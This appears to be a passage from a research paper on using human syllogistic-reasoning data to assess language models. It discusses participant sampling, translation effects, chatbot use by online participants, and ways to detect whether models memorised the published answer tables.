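Most of the human answers come from students in the United States and Italy, well-educated German speakers, and people who do paid tasks online. Researchers have usually excluded anyone with training in logic, and a benchmark built this way leaves out the people who reason most like a current model. Elqayam and Evans regard the preference for untrained participants and unfamiliar problems as a bias that comes from treating logic as the standard.

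Performance clearly depends on who takes part. Selection, rather than country, could explain the entire gap between the Columbia and Milan students, because the American university was highly selective and the Italian one was not.

The kinds of mistake people make seem to be more consistent across groups. Children show the figural effect and have trouble with the same sorts of problem as adults, according to Khemlani and Johnson-Laird. Morosi and colleagues found that speakers of Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish all went beyond the literal meaning of conditionals. But all four languages are European, three are closely related, and the researchers recruited all the speakers through Prolific. The English speakers were also about 12 years older on average than the Catalan speakers, which would complicate any comparison between the two groups.

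The task may not carry over to other cultures. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird mention research with people from a culture without writing, who tended to answer from personal knowledge instead of from the premises. They would reason hypothetically about things nobody could know, such as a distant planet. If they had been given the 64 problems about artists and bakers, their answers might have shown mainly whether they were willing to reason from the premises.

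Translation can also change the problem. In English, experimenters can write "all the artists" instead of "all artists" to imply that there are some. They can't make the distinction this way in Italian, which ordinarily uses the article in both cases (*tutti gli artisti*). To use the table for a model in another language, researchers need answers from speakers of that language as well as translated problems.

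Online studies reach a wider range of people, but some participants in the newest ones may have asked a chatbot. If a share c of them do so, and the chatbot is always right, a problem with a true accuracy of h will appear to have an accuracy of

(1 − c)h + c.

If 10% of the answers come from models that are always correct, measured accuracy on the syllogism AI2 rises only from 90% to 91%, but accuracy on EA1 rises from 3% to nearly 13%. The distortion is greatest for the hardest problems, which are the most useful for detecting human-like mistakes. A model compared with these data might then look more human because some of the answers attributed to people came from models.

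Ordinary attention checks don't detect participants who use chatbots. Morosi and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than six of nine filler questions right, which catches careless people, but a chatbot would pass easily. Better warning signs are unusually good results on EA1 and AE2 and long, correct answers typed in a few seconds. Excluding everyone with a high score would be a mistake, since it would also remove people who are good at logic. Supervised laboratory sessions avoid the problem, but they limit the sample to students who live nearby, as before.

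### Problems that models may have seen

Chater and Oaksford published their table of human answers in 1999, and Khemlani and Johnson-Laird published theirs in 2012. Textbooks have listed the valid syllogisms for much longer. A language model's training data could include all of this. A model that has learned the list of valid forms will be more accurate and, on many problems, less like people. If a model has learned the human percentages, it could reproduce them when a researcher asks how people would answer.

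Eisape and colleagues note that models learn from text that reflects human beliefs and inferences. If a model picks up a common mistake from ordinary arguments, that is an interesting fact about the model rather than contamination. But if it has learned the test results themselves, a match with the table of human answers is little evidence of how it would do on anything else.

Using new terms is the easiest precaution, since it stops a model from repeating a sentence it has seen. But "No hunters are analysts, all analysts are swimmers" is still recognisably EA1. Changing the wording in other ways tests a little more, since Song and colleagues found many reports of models that answer differently when a prompt is rephrased but its logical content stays the same. People also react to wording, so human participants should see the new version as well.

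New quantifiers go further because they change the logic. Chater and Oaksford tested people on syllogisms with "most" and "few", and their theory makes predictions for all 80 of the extra combinations, but those results have also been public for a long time. Problems with numbers are better in this respect because researchers can produce as many as they need. In an example from Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, there are five students in a room, of whom at least three are joggers, at least three are writers and at least three are dancers. Must at least one student be all three? No, because two could be joggers and writers, two writers and dancers, and one a jogger and dancer.

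If "three or more" becomes "four or more", the answer is yes. Five students with at most two activities each can fill only 10 places, and the premises now require at least 12. A conclusion of this kind follows whenever the three minimums add up to more than twice the number of students. Researchers can therefore write pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite correct answers, then collect new human answers to them.

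Sampling error in the 2012 percentages can also help detect whether a model has memorised the table. A model of people in general can't predict that error, so even one that gave the true population shares exactly would miss the table slightly, by a total variation distance of about 0.04 on a problem with true shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. If a model comes much closer than that across many rows, it has probably learned the printed figures, or its developers have fitted it to them. A model that has memorised the table only roughly would pass the test, so passing doesn't rule out contamination.

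The strongest check for whether models have seen the published answers is a new set of human answers that stays private until the models have been tested, as the PRECORE challenge organisers planned for theories of reasoning. The new set should use the same instructions and response format as the old data, because a change in procedure could also cause a drop in fit. Researchers can then compare each model's distance from the old and new tables, and do the same for an earlier human sample. If the model's fit gets much worse on the new data while the human sample's does not, the model probably owed part of its earlier success to having seen the answers.
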